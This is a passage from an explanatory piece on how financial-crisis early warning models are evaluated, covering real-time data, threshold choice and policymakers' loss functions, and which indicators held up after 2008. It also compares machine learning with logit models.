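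They scored each model twice, first using the figures as they stood in June 2015 and then using the indicator forecasts available to officials around the start of each year. Two of the models were single indicators with a threshold: the change in import cover (how many months of imports a country's reserves could pay for) and the current account balance. The third was a logit regression, which is similar to a probit and combines many indicators.

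| Model | Crises caught, revised data | Crises caught, early estimates | False alarms, revised data | False alarms, early estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Import cover, strict threshold | 2 | 0 | 9 | 4 |
| Import cover, loose threshold | 6 | 4 | 19 | 17 |
| Current account, strict threshold | 4 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Current account, loose threshold | 5 | 5 | 18 | 20 |
| Logit regression | 5 | 3 | 11 | 2 |

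The models caught fewer crises with early estimates than with revised data in four of the five comparisons. The exception was the loose current account threshold, which caught five crises with both but gave an alarm in more than two thirds of all country-years. The logit result is harder to judge because false alarms fell even more than correct ones. With early estimates, three of its five alarms were right, compared with five of 16 with revised data. Boonman and colleagues prefer the revised-data result because they think a missed crisis is worse than a false alarm. There were only six crises, so one or two different outcomes could change these results.

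They suggest that early estimates do worse because consensus forecasts smooth out extremes. In one series they show, forecasters first predicted a value of 4.5 for 2012 in 2011, then lowered it to 0.2 in early 2012. The first official figure was −2.3, and by 2015 it had been revised to −6.9. An indicator like this might be far beyond its threshold in the final data but never have crossed it in the numbers officials saw at the time.

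Part of the gap comes from forecasting error, since the early estimates were forecasts and not first official releases. But Boonman and colleagues also cite a 2003 study by Gunther and Moore, who used first releases in a model of banking trouble and found that it too performed worse than with revised data. The disadvantage of using early data may be larger than the logit figures suggest, because no early estimates existed for several of the logit model's indicators, such as government debt and domestic credit, so both runs used revised figures for those.

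### New kinds of crisis

Berg and Pattillo expected 1997 to be a hard test, partly because few statistics captured the weaknesses in banks and companies that many economists blamed for the crisis. Others thought the crisis was more like a bank run, in which foreign lenders panicked and pulled their money out of otherwise sound economies. None of the three models included short-term foreign debt relative to reserves, the natural measure of exposure to such a panic.

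A missing indicator doesn't fully explain the failure, however. Berg and Pattillo tried adding short-term debt to the Frankel–Rose model in hindsight, and still couldn't get useful forecasts for 1997. The crises also had familiar features. Sachs thought Thailand in 1997 looked much like Mexico in 1994, with an overvalued currency and a boom in bank lending, much of it for real estate. Every round of crises has some new features, so a warning system has to cope with them.

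### Small changes that decide success

Economists also have to choose a model's specification, meaning which variables go in, how to measure them and how to combine them. The Sachs–Tornell–Velasco model shows how much can depend on those choices. Its equation is

severity = β₁ + β₂R + β₃L + β₄(R × low reserves) + β₅(L × low reserves) + β₆(R × weak economy) + β₇(L × weak economy)

R is the change in the real exchange rate, and L is the growth of bank lending. "Low reserves" and "weak economy" are each 1 if the description fits a country and 0 otherwise, so R and L can have larger effects in vulnerable countries. The original study estimated the equation's seven coefficients from 20 countries in a single episode. The equation explained 69 percent of the variation in severity. When Berg and Pattillo used revised data and added three countries, that figure fell to 44 percent, and the coefficients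 changed substantially.

In 1998 Tornell published a very similar model that seemed to show that the approach could work. Using coefficients estimated only from the 1994–95 crises, it predicted the pattern of 1997 about as well as the signals model had. But he had made several small changes to the specification after 1997, so his choice of equation could reflect the crises it was being tested on. When two other economists, Bussière and Mulder, tried Tornell's model on the crises of 1998, it performed poorly.

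The Frankel–Rose model had a related problem, in that a better fit to past crises did not lead to better predictions of new ones. Berg and Pattillo improved its fit by changing how it measured reserves and adding a measure of openness to trade. At a 25 percent cutoff, the original version caught 26 of 60 past crashes and the revised version caught 38. But the revised version's ranking for 1997 was worse, with a correlation of 0.12 instead of 0.33.

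Berg and Pattillo conclude that the only tough enough test of a model is how well it predicts crises that happen after its design is complete. For AI acceleration, that would mean publishing the indicators, their exact definitions and the thresholds before anyone knows how events turn out.

### When people react to the warning

A published warning can also change what it is meant to predict. Berg and Pattillo note that policymakers tend to respond to the most obvious indicators from the last crisis, so an early warning system that works at first might stop working after publication. They call this a version of the Lucas critique, economist Robert Lucas's argument that patterns in past data can stop holding once governments base policy on them, because people change their behaviour.

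Investors may react to warnings too. If they all watch one indicator, a bad reading could make them sell and cause a crisis that would not otherwise have happened. The mistaken warning would then be recorded as correct, whereas a warning that leads a government to avert a crisis is recorded as a false alarm. A model's record could therefore look better or worse than it deserves.

Neither study measures the size of these effects. The effects probably explain little of what went wrong in 1997, because the models were too new for many people to have acted on them. They would matter more for a system that governments and markets had followed for years.

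### Measuring vulnerability instead of timing

Defenders of the models argue that they can't be expected to predict exactly when a crisis will start. The IMF (2009) describes nearly all crises as a combination of an underlying vulnerability and a specific event that triggers the crisis. Economists may be able to measure the vulnerability but not foresee the event. In some theories of currency crises, a weak country can go years without an attack on its currency, until investors change their minds about what other investors will do.

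The record partly supports this view. Brazil and the Philippines, the two countries at the top of the signals model's forecast for 1997, were both in real danger, even though they look like bad mistakes in Berg and Pattillo's ranking. Edison, who used a slightly lower cutoff to define a crisis, dates one in the Philippines to December 1997. Brazil abandoned its exchange rate peg in January 1999, one month too late for a warning in December 1996 to count as correct.

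The model's rankings of Thailand and Indonesia are harder to defend. It placed both in the less vulnerable half of countries, but they were among the three that the 1997 crisis hit hardest. The correlation of 0.54 also comes from a single year, so it is weak evidence of how well the ranking would do in another.

Edison recommends using the models as a diagnostic tool to find countries that need closer attention, alongside the usual monitoring by specialists. A false alarm then takes up some of an analyst's time. The same error rate would be much harder to accept if governments had to take expensive action after every alarm.

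Berg and Pattillo also questioned whether the model needed thresholds. In related work, they used the same data and crisis definition in a probit regression, which can let risk rise gradually with each indicator. Its forecasts were generally better than the signals model's, and they found little evidence that crossing a particular threshold had special significance.

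## Where should the threshold sit when misses and false alarms both cost?

Choosing a threshold by its noise-to-signal ratio alone would have worked badly before the Asian crises. In Berg and Pattillo's test, the 50 percent cutoff had a lower, and so better, ratio than the 25 percent cutoff (0.07 compared with 0.61), but it caught only 4 percent of the pre-crisis months. To choose sensibly between the two, officials have to decide how much worse it is to miss a crisis than to react to a false alarm.

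### Why the ratio favours alarms that rarely sound

A threshold that almost never gives a false alarm has a good (low) noise-to-signal ratio even if it misses nearly every crisis. A model with one correct alarm in twenty years and no false ones would have a ratio of zero, the best possible. Raising the threshold usually lowers the ratio, because the remaining alarms come from the most extreme readings, which tend to be the most reliable. Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2017), in *Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction*, cite earlier studies in which minimising the ratio led to extreme thresholds and, when crises were rare, to a high share of missed crises.

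Scores for such strict cutoffs also depend on very few observations. The 50 percent cutoff had a ratio of 0.07 based on a single false alarm, and two more would have raised it to 0.22. In *How to evaluate an early warning system?*, Candelon, Dumitrescu and Hurlin (2010) criticize economists for declaring one model better than another because its ratio was lower, without testing whether the difference could be due to chance.

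One remedy is to set a minimum hit rate first. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, consider only thresholds that would have caught at least two thirds of past crises, and choose the one with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio. In *Early warning indicators of banking crises*, Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann use this rule because they don't know how policymakers would weigh the two kinds of error.

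### Putting a weight on each error

Other economists put the weights into the calculation. Demirguc-Kunt and Detragiache (2000), in *Monitoring Banking Sector Fragility*, designed a monitoring system for banking crises that decision makers could adjust to their own preferences between misses and false alarms. Alessi and Detken (2009), in *'Real Time' Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles*, use a simple formula for the policymaker's loss:

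loss = θ × miss rate + (1 − θ) × false alarm rate

The miss rate is C/(A+C), the share of pre-crisis periods without a signal. The weight θ (theta) lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value means the policymaker minds misses more. (Many papers call the two errors "type I" and "type II", but they disagree on which is which. Alessi and Detken use type I for a miss, and Berg and Pattillo use it for a false alarm.)

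A policymaker can always do without the model. Never raising an alarm means missing every crisis, for a loss of θ. Always raising one means a false alarm in every calm period, for a loss of 1 − θ. A model is worth having only if it beats the better of these two options, so Alessi and Detken define

usefulness = min(θ, 1 − θ) − loss

The counts from the Asian test give the following results.

| | 25% cutoff | 50% cutoff |
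|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 91/122 = 0.746 | 117/122 = 0.959 |
| False alarm rate | 52/338 = 0.154 | 1/338 = 0.003 |
| Loss at θ = 0.5 | 0.450 | 0.481 |
| Usefulness at θ = 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.019 |
| Loss at θ = 0.8 | 0.627 | 0.768 |
| Usefulness at θ = 0.8 | −0.427 | −0.568 |

At θ = 0.5 the 25 percent cutoff is the better one, although it ranks worse by ratio. It still isn't very good, because its usefulness is only a tenth of the 0.5 that a perfect model would have.

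At θ = 0.8, always sounding the alarm has a loss of 0.2, well below the model's at either cutoff. Drehmann and Juselius point out that intervening in every period amounts to setting a permanent standard, such as a minimum capital requirement for banks. If misses are bad enough and the model is weak enough, officials do better by always taking precautions than by waiting for a signal.

A noise-to-signal ratio below 1 therefore shows only that a signal is useful to someone with the right preferences, and the range of those preferences can be narrow. For the 25 percent cutoff, usefulness is positive only if θ lies between about 0.38 and 0.53. Alessi and Detken tested 89 indicators on costly asset price booms in 18 OECD countries and similarly found that the best ones would help policymakers who disliked misses and false alarms about equally.

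Their formula assigns no loss to a correct alarm. An earlier version by Bussière and Fratzscher assigns a loss to every alarm, right or wrong. The earlier version suits a system where each alarm leads to expensive precautions.

### What equal weights mean when crises are rare

Setting θ at 0.5 gives equal weight to the miss rate and the false alarm rate, but not to a single miss and a single false alarm, because the two rates have different denominators. The Asian test had 122 pre-crisis months and 338 calm ones, so one missed month adds 2.8 times as much to the loss as one false alarm. In the imaginary example from the first section, with 24 calm months per pre-crisis month, it would add 24 times as much.

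Sarlin, in *On policymakers' loss function and the evaluation of early warning systems*, corrects for this by including the base rate. In his version, each error counts as a share of all N observations:

loss = μ × C/N + (1 − μ) × B/N

μ (mu) is now the weight on an individual missed month, so μ = 0.5 means that one miss is as bad as one false alarm. By that standard, the 25 percent cutoff is worse than having no model. It produced 143 errors (91 misses and 52 false alarms), while a policymaker who never raised an alarm would have made 122. The 50 percent cutoff produced 118.

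The choice is easier to follow if the weight is the number of false alarms that would be as bad as one missed month. Multiplying each option's missed months by that weight and adding its false alarms then shows which option does the least total harm.

| False alarms as bad as one missed month | Cheapest option |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 0.2 | Never raise an alarm |
| 0.2 to 2.0 | 50% cutoff |
| 2.0 to 3.1 | 25% cutoff |
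| More than 3.1 | Always raise an alarm |

Such a number could come from the simple model that Drehmann and Juselius use. In it, a false alarm costs as much as the precautions, and a miss costs the damage that precautions would have prevented, minus the cost of the precautions. Suppose a crisis would cost 32 percent of a year's GDP, roughly the median loss for high-income countries, and precautions cost 1 percent. If precautions prevent a tenth of the damage, a miss is 2.2 times as bad as a false alarm, and the 25 percent cutoff is the best option in the table. If they prevent half, a miss is 15 times as bad, and permanent precautions are best. Officials rarely know these costs. Drehmann and Juselius cite a simulation in which realistic assumptions were compatible with caring almost only about misses, or almost only about false alarms.

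Alessi and Detken (2014) objected in *On policymakers' loss functions and the evaluation of early warning systems* that Sarlin's approach is sensitive to small changes in the preference parameter and hard to use for policy, and they recommended keeping the simpler formula. The disagreement is partly about presentation, because Sarlin and von Schweinitz show that any μ can be converted into a θ that leads to the same threshold. But the conversion depends on the base rate, so θ has to fall if crises become rarer while the policymaker still weighs a single miss against a single false alarm in the same way.

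### Setting the cutoff before looking at the data

For a model that estimates probabilities, Sarlin and von Schweinitz argue that there is no need to search past data for the best cutoff. Raising an alarm is worthwhile when the expected cost of staying silent, p × μ, exceeds the expected cost of a false alarm, (1 − p) × (1 − μ). That simplifies to

p > 1 − μ

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, μ is 0.8 and the cutoff should be 20 percent. A given cutoff also implies how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Deutsche Bank advised leaving a currency once the chance of a 10 percent devaluation passed 2.1 percent, which makes sense if being caught in the devaluation costs an investor about 47 times as much as leaving needlessly.

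A fixed cutoff prevents alarms from switching on or off when a country's risk has not changed. Sarlin and von Schweinitz re-estimated a model of systemic financial crises every quarter from 2005 to 2009, choosing the best-fitting cutoff each time. With μ at 0.8, the cutoff moved between about 13 and 28 percent, so a country with a steady 25 percent risk could have gone from alarm to no alarm.

Optimising the cutoff can also make a worthless model look useful. In simulations where the indicators had no connection to the events, optimised cutoffs produced a usefulness of 0.03 with 100 observations and 0.01 with 1,000. On new data, the fixed cutoffs did slightly better on average than the optimised ones, though the difference was not statistically significant in most simulations. The journal version, *Optimizing Policymakers' Loss Functions in Crisis Prediction* (2021), describes the fixed cutoffs'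 performance as "similar or better".

The rule assumes that the model's probabilities are right. This is a strong assumption for early warning models, because Kaminsky's and Edison's highest probabilities were far apart.

### Comparing indicators without choosing θ

When economists can't agree on θ, they can still compare indicators by testing every possible threshold. They plot the hit rate against the false alarm rate at each threshold and join the points to form a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is so strict that no period has a signal, and ends at the top right, where every period has one. The curve for an indicator with no information follows the diagonal between those corners, because its hit rate always equals its false alarm rate. The curve for a better indicator bends towards the top left.

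The area under the curve summarises the result in one number, which is 0.5 for a useless indicator and 1 for a perfect one. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen pre-crisis period has a more alarming reading than a randomly chosen calm one. Joining the two points from the Asian test to the corners with straight lines gives an area of about 0.55, although results for more cutoffs could raise that figure.

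The curve also shows why minimising the noise-to-signal ratio is a poor way to choose a threshold. The ratio is the inverse of the slope of a straight line from the bottom left corner to a point on the curve. A typical curve rises steeply and then flattens, so the line is steepest, and the ratio lowest, for points close to the corner, where there are hardly any signals. The BIS economists' minimum hit rate rules out those points.

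The area says nothing about which threshold to use, and it can hide differences that matter a great deal to someone who has to choose one. Imagine two indicators:

| | Hit rate at its best threshold | False alarm rate | Area under the curve | Usefulness at θ = 0.2 | Usefulness at θ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious indicator | 50% | 0% | 0.75 | 0.1 | None |
| Sensitive indicator | 100% | 50% | 0.75 | None | 0.1 |

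The areas are equal, but a policymaker who mainly fears false alarms would want only the first indicator, and one who mainly fears missing a crisis would want only the second. Candelon and colleagues list several other measures for choosing a cutoff, including the Youden index, which is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate. The index has no explicit preference parameter, but maximising it gives the same threshold as setting θ to 0.5.

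### Which months count as calm?

All these scores depend on how economists classify the months. The original signals method counted recovery months as calm, which causes post-crisis bias.

In the imaginary example, the indicator gave 144 false signals in 1,152 calm months. Suppose 48 of those months were recovery periods after the two crises, and the indicator signaled in 36 of them. Leaving them out reduces the false alarm rate from 12.5 to 9.8 percent and raises precision from 20 to 25 percent. The bias can also work the other way. A currency is usually cheap after a devaluation, so an indicator of overvaluation will seldom signal then, and counting those months as calm understates its false alarm rate.

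Bussière and Fratzscher dealt with this in 2006 by giving their model a third state for recovery, alongside crisis and calm. A simpler and more common solution is to drop the recovery months, as Aldasoro and colleagues do. Someone still has to decide when a recovery ended, which is easier years later than at the time, when an official has to know whether to start taking signals seriously again.

The length of the signal window matters just as much. Suppose a country has one crisis. An early indicator signals in each of the 36 months before it, and a late indicator signals only in the last six.

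| Window | Early indicator: hit rate | Early indicator: precision | Late indicator: hit rate | Late indicator: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 100% | 33% | 50% | 100% |
| 24 months | 100% | 67% | 25% | 100% |
| 36 months | 100% | 100% | 17% | 100% |

A longer window makes the early indicator look better and the late one look worse, though the signals are the same. The windows in real studies differ by about this much. Alessi and Detken used 18 months, Kaminsky and her co-authors 24, and the BIS economists 36. The BIS study also counts a crisis as caught if there was a signal at any time in those 36 months, so its noise-to-signal ratios look better than ratios based on the share of pre-crisis months with a signal.

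Aldasoro and colleagues calculate the area under the curve separately for each quarter before a crisis, rather than relying on a single window. Three of their indicators behave very differently. One is the debt service ratio, the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments.

| Indicator | 1 quarter before | 8 quarters before | 12 quarters before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt service ratio | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
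| Property prices compared with trend | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Growth of foreign currency debt relative to GDP | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.45 |

Property prices help predict a crisis two years ahead but are useless just before one, because by then their growth has often slowed or they have begun to fall. Foreign currency debt is informative only shortly before a crisis, which is too late for a regulator who needs two years to build up bank capital.

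### Who decides how bad a miss is?

Choosing the weight on misses means judging who should bear which losses, and the people who choose it may have interests of their own. Alessi and Detken thought that central bankers' θ was probably below 0.5, meaning they would sooner miss a costly boom than act on a false alarm. A central bank that misses a boom can soften the bust by cutting interest rates and lending to banks, but one that acts on a false alarm faces public anger for having "spoiled the party". Even a correct intervention may bring criticism, because nobody can see the crisis it prevented. Alessi and Detken, writing in January 2009, allowed that the financial crisis might have raised the average θ.

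A central banker might prefer a low θ for these reasons, but people who would lose their jobs in a crisis might want a higher one. *In Defense of Early Warning Signals* (Bussière, 2013) adds that even policymakers who take a model seriously may not act on it, depending on their incentives.

Official users have mostly avoided naming a θ. The BIS economists instead set two thresholds by minimum hit rate, a red one that caught at least two thirds of past crises and an amber one that caught at least 90 percent. For household debt service, the red zone starts at 1.4 percentage points above a country's 20-year average and the amber zone at 0.6. In June 2017, Korea, Russia and Thailand were in the red zone and five more countries were in the amber zone, so requiring a 90 percent hit rate instead of two thirds would have raised the number of flagged countries from three to eight. The economists present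 the colours as a first step in a broader analysis, and no regulator has to act on them.

The legal authority to act often lies with someone other than the economists who set the thresholds. *Operationalising the countercyclical capital buffer* (Detken, Weeken and colleagues, 2014) provided the analysis for guidance to the authorities that set the buffer. The guidance came from the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system. In Denmark, according to the Systemic Risk Council's *The Countercyclical Capital Buffer*, the council reviews the buffer every quarter and can recommend a change, but the minister for business sets the rate. The minister can therefore weigh misses and false alarms differently from the experts without stating a number.

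Many European regulators seem to prefer not to depend on a signal. In *From Official Guidelines to Practice*, a study from Austria's central bank, Döme and Sigmund find that regulators do not strictly follow the international rules for the buffer. They often keep it above zero whatever the state of the credit cycle, which is close to the "always raise an alarm" option in the calculations above. Döme and Sigmund estimate that if such rules had existed before the 2007–08 crisis, banks would have had enough capital to avoid government help.

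## Which indicators kept their value after 2008?

The 2008 financial crisis let economists test the indicators they had proposed in years of earlier research, because it struck most of the world within months. The first large test found almost no indicators that worked. Later studies had more success, especially with credit booms, but most of them used tests that were easier than real forecasting.

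### A search through 63 possible causes

Rose and Spiegel (2009), in *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, tried to explain why the crisis hurt some of 107 countries more than others. This should have been easier than forecasting, because they already knew that a crisis had happened.

They had four measures of the damage: GDP growth in 2008, and the changes in the stock market, the exchange rate and the country's credit rating. None of these captures severity on its own, so they used a model with two kinds of equation:

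measure of damage = β × severity + error

severity = γ × possible cause + error

Severity can't be observed directly, so the model estimates it from what the four measures have in common. It estimates γ, the effect of the possible cause, at the same time. The second equation also controls for each country's population and income. The ranking was mostly plausible, with Iceland, Ukraine and Estonia among the countries hit hardest. But Japan looked only mildly affected, partly because the yen rose while Japan's economy shrank.

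All the possible causes dated from 2006 or earlier, so they could not be results of the crisis. They covered bank regulation, credit, asset prices, foreign debt, reserves, government budgets, political institutions and geography. Rose and Spiegel added them to the model one at a time.

In the main version, seven of the 63 causes were statistically significant at the 5 percent level, meaning a cause with no effect would give so strong a result less than one time in 20. Rose and Spiegel then changed the method in four ways. Only the growth of the stock market relative to GDP between 2003 and 2006 stayed significant throughout. House price growth over the same years had no significant effect in any version. The current account balance was significant until they accounted for each country's region and income group. The effect of short-term debt relative to reserves changed sign when they dropped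 the exchange rate from the measures of damage.

### How many indicators would look useful by luck?

Suppose an economist tests 60 indicators that have no connection with crises. Each has a 5 percent chance of looking significant, so on average 60 × 0.05 = 3 of them will. If the tests are independent, the chance that none of them does is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 percent, so there is about a 95 percent chance that at least one useless indicator will look significant.

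If 63 useless indicators were independent, they would produce just over three false finds on average, and seven or more about 4 percent of the time. Rose and Spiegel's seven would then be slightly more than expected from luck. But several of the seven measure foreign debt or reserves, and overlapping indicators tend to succeed or fail together, so the chance of seven or more false finds is higher than 4 percent.

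A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Here, a result would pass only if a useless indicator would produce one at least as strong no more than 0.08 percent of the time. Judging by the published estimates and their margins of error, three of the seven causes would pass: the stock market boom, short-term debt relative to reserves, and borrowing on international capital markets. The last two changed sign when Rose and Spiegel dropped the exchange rate, so the correction would have let through two results that depended on one version of the model.

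Testing indicators on new crises is a better way to remove those that passed the first test by luck. If three useless indicators pass the first test, each has only a 5 percent chance of passing again on an independent set of crises, so the average number left falls to 0.15. Reanalysing the old crises in a different way doesn't have this effect, because the same lucky patterns are still in the data.

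Strict tests also reject good indicators when crises are few. Suppose 10 of the 60 indicators are useful, but the sample is so small that the test detects each of them only half the time. On average, the economist will select five useful indicators and 2.5 useless ones, so a third of the indicators selected will be useless. Someone choosing among dozens of measures of AI progress would face the same problem and would have no past events on which to run even the first test.

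### Who suffers, and when?

Rose and Spiegel concluded that early warning models were unlikely to predict future crises accurately. A warning system has to identify which countries are in danger and when the crisis will hit, and Rose and Spiegel had failed to identify the countries even with hindsight.

Rose and Spiegel considered three explanations for the failure, apart from bad data. The causes may have differed from country to country. A single global shock may have hit every country, with none of the 63 causes related to how well each withstood it. Or the crisis may have spread from the United States through links their model left out. They tested this third explanation in a companion paper on 85 countries by adding each country's trade and financial ties to the United States, and found no strong evidence for it. If anything, countries with more exposure to the United States did slightly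 better.

This is good evidence that it is hard to predict which countries a global crisis will hurt most, but weaker evidence about whether its timing can be predicted. Comparing countries at one moment can't detect a factor that raised the risk for all of them together. If credit was growing too fast almost everywhere in 2006, that could have been a valuable warning, but it would not explain why Iceland fared worse than China.

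The choice of variables may also have hidden a real pattern. The main credit variables were levels, such as private credit as a share of GDP in 2006, so a country with a large, long-established banking system could look the same as one in a lending boom. Adding causes one at a time would also miss a danger that arises only when two occur together. The sample also covers only one shock, however many countries it includes.

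### Reserves and the exchange rate

Frankel and Saravelos (2012), in *Can Leading Indicators Assess Country Vulnerability?*, guarded against chance findings by choosing their indicators from earlier research. They counted how many of 83 studies, nearly all from before the crisis, had found each indicator significant. The top three were central bank reserves (50 studies), the real exchange rate (48) and GDP (25). Credit was significant in 22.

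Frankel and Saravelos then tested these indicators on six measures of damage in 2008–09, including falls in output, currency depreciation and whether the country needed an IMF programme. Countries with more reserves in 2007 consistently fared better. A recent rise in the real exchange rate predicted devaluation and pressure on the currency. Rose and Spiegel had found no significant effect in their main model for either the real exchange rate or reserves measured in months of imports. Frankel and Saravelos think they got stronger results because they measured the damage from late 2008 to early 2009, when the shock was at its worst, while the earlier papers used annual data.

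This test was only partly out of sample. The indicators came from older research, but Frankel and Saravelos estimated the effects from the 2008–09 crisis itself, so nobody could have used those estimates in 2007. They also took the global shock as given and looked for the countries most vulnerable to it. Their results are statistical associations, which don't translate into a hit rate or a false alarm rate.

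*Stories of the Twentieth Century for the Twenty-First* (Gourinchas and Obstfeld, 2012) accounts for the timing of crises by following countries from 1973 to 2010. Growth in domestic credit and a rising real exchange rate were the most reliable predictors of crises in both rich and emerging economies. In emerging economies, higher reserves also went with a much lower probability of crisis.

Slides from the 2011 Growth Week of the International Growth Centre, an economic research organisation, describe a model of the same kind, estimated on the same years, and add two qualifications. The real exchange rate did not help predict banking crises in advanced economies. Reserves may also be partly a result of safety, because a country at low risk of crisis may find it easier to build them up. If so, a country that borrowed to increase its reserves might score better on this indicator without becoming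 much safer. The model predicted crises one to three years ahead, but it was estimated on data that included 2008, so its success in that crisis was not an out-of-sample result.

### Credit booms combined with asset price booms

The strongest figures come from *Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022), which covers 42 countries from 1950 to 2016. In this sample, credit growth alone predicted crises only modestly. Even a very large increase in credit growth, of two standard deviations, raised the probability of a crisis within three years by about 11 percentage points.

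The results were much stronger when they combined credit with asset prices. They put a country in the "red zone" for businesses if, over three years, business credit had grown faster relative to GDP than in 80 percent of all observations, and share prices had risen faster than in two thirds of them. In practice, this meant that credit had grown by at least 9 percent of GDP. The household red zone uses household credit and house prices in the same way. (It has nothing to do with the BIS economists' red zone for debt service.)

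In the business red zone, the chance of a crisis within three years was 45 percent. It was 19 percent when business credit had grown as fast but share price growth was in the bottom third, and 11 percent when share prices had boomed but credit growth was average. When both were average, it was 8 percent.

| Red zone | Precision | Share of crises caught | False alarm rate | Noise-to-signal ratio |
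|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 45% (34 of 75) | 40% (20 of 50) | 11% | 0.27 |
| Household | 37% (42 of 114) | 48% (21 of 44) | 16% | 0.33 |
| Either | 36% (61 of 170) | 64% (32 of 50) | 21% | 0.33 |
| Both at once | 79% (15 of 19) | 16% (7 of 44) | 3% | 0.18 |

As in the BIS study, a crisis counts as caught if there was a signal in the three years before it. The false alarm rate is the share of non-crisis years that came within three years after a red zone. When either zone counts as a signal, more than a third of crises still came without warning. Requiring both zones makes the signals far more reliable but misses five crises out of six.

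The red zone usually gives officials enough time. When the business signal was right, it first appeared 2.9 years before the crisis on average. But a signal can come too early. The United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006, and its crisis began in 2007. The signals in 2002 and 2003 count as false alarms because they came so early, although an official who acted on them would have been responding to the same housing boom.

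Greenwood and his co-authors set the cutoffs using the whole sample, so the signals for 1990 depend partly on what happened after 2008. To test the effect, they recalculated each year's cutoffs using only earlier data. The increase in the probability of a crisis fell from 38 to 34 percentage points in the business red zone and from 30 to 24 in the household red zone. When they instead ended the analysis in 2000, before the global crisis could affect the estimates, the business result hardly changed and the household result became stronger. The results weakened somewhat when they also set the cutoffs from pre-2000 data, because credit growth of only 6.7 percent of GDP was then enough for the business red zone.

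These checks show that the pattern already existed in the older data, but not that an economist in 2000 would have picked this combination over the others available. Greenwood and colleagues reply that they did not invent the theory to fit 2008, because the idea that credit-fuelled booms end in crises is decades old. That reduces the risk that they found the pattern by chance, but they still chose three-year growth rates, and cutoffs of a fifth and a third, after the crisis.

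Their work also answers part of Rose and Spiegel's pessimism about timing. In 2007 Germany was nowhere near either red zone, but about a third of the countries in the sample were in each. When Greenwood and his co-authors added these worldwide shares to the model, it put the risk of a German crisis within three years at 37 percent, and Germany had one in 2008. The estimate also used later data, so it is an explanation in hindsight, but it illustrates a danger common to many countries that a comparison between countries in a single year would miss.

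### Which indicators worked in a simulated forecast?

Beutel, List and von Schweinitz (2018), in *An evaluation of early warning models for systemic banking crises*, tested their models under conditions closer to those a real forecaster faces. Their data covered 15 advanced economies and 22 banking crises since 1970. For every quarter from mid-2005 to the end of 2016, they estimated the models using only earlier observations, then predicted whether a crisis would start five to 12 quarters later. They left out observations that were too recent for a forecaster to know whether a crisis would follow within that window.

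The models were scored by relative usefulness, which is Alessi and Detken's usefulness measure divided by its maximum possible value. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does only as well as always or never raising an alarm scores 0. When the policymaker gives equal weight to the missed-crisis rate and the false alarm rate, the score is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate.

The best model was a logit regression with ten indicators, which scored 0.61. Beutel and his co-authors also tried smaller groups of indicators separately:

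| Indicators in the logit model | Out-of-sample relative usefulness |
|---|---|
| Credit, house prices and share prices | 0.37 |
| Current account, real exchange rate and oil price | 0.44 |
| Growth, investment, inflation and interest rates | −0.24 |
| All ten | 0.61 |

Headline economic figures such as growth and inflation, used without the other indicators, did worse than having no model. In the full model, the current account, credit relative to its trend (the credit-to-GDP gap), investment and house prices mattered most. The real exchange rate had almost no effect, which fits the earlier finding that it did not help predict banking crises in advanced economies. It had been the best single indicator in the studies of the 1990s, which mostly covered emerging economies and currency crises. An indicator's value can therefore depend heavily on the kind of crisis and country.

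Credit has the broadest support as an indicator of banking crises. Reserves matter more for emerging economies. House prices are harder to judge. They helped in this test and in the household red zone, but in Rose and Spiegel's comparison they did not explain which countries suffered in 2008. These results may be compatible, since house prices may help predict a crisis without predicting how much damage it will do in each country.

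Even this test involved some hindsight, because Beutel and his co-authors already knew what had gone wrong in 2008 when they chose the indicators, although they chose them on economic grounds and did not search for the best combination. The test period also contains essentially one wave of crises, which may be why the logit model scored higher out of sample than the 0.51 it scored on the full data.

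### Did machine learning help?

Machine learning methods can find complicated patterns that an economist hasn't specified in advance. A decision tree sorts observations through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether credit grew by more than a certain amount. A random forest averages the predictions of many such trees. Since crises seem to follow combinations of problems, one might expect these methods to do better than a logit regression.

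In the comparison by Beutel and colleagues, they did much better on the data used to build them and much worse on new data. These are the scores with all ten indicators:

| Method | Relative usefulness, in-sample | Relative usefulness, out-of-sample |
|---|---|---|
| Logit regression | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Decision tree | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Nearest neighbours (compares each case with similar past ones) | 0.96 | −0.06 |
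| Random forest | 0.99 | −0.003 |
| Support vector machine (draws a boundary between crisis and calm) | 0.93 | −0.19 |

The random forest went from almost perfect to useless. Beutel and his co-authors attribute this to overfitting, in which a flexible model learns chance features of past data along with the real pattern. They use an example to show why a near-perfect score is suspicious. If the true risk of a crisis is 80 percent in half of all periods and 20 percent in the other half, someone who knew these probabilities exactly and raised an alarm in every high-risk period would have a hit rate of 80 percent and a false alarm rate of 20 percent, for a score of 0.6. A model that scores 0.99 on such data must have fitted chance outcomes as well as the underlying risk.

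Bluwstein, Buckmann and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Credit growth, the yield curve and financial crisis prediction* (2021), first issued by the Bank of England. They tried to predict crises one or two years ahead in 17 advanced economies, with data going back to 1870. Most of their machine learning models did better than logit regression on data not used to fit them. With both models set to catch 80 percent of crises, the best one, a variant of the random forest, had a false alarm rate of 18 percent, compared with 31 percent for the logit. At the base rate in their sample, about 8 percent, the lower false alarm rate would raise precision from roughly 18 to 27 percent.

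One likely reason for the disagreement is the amount of data. Bluwstein and her co-authors had data on 49 crises, while Beutel and his had 22, only about 13 of them from before 2008. A flexible model needs many examples to distinguish a real pattern from a coincidence. Even the logit model performed worse when Beutel and his co-authors removed the 1970s, about a sixth of their observations. They acknowledge that machine learning might do better on larger datasets.

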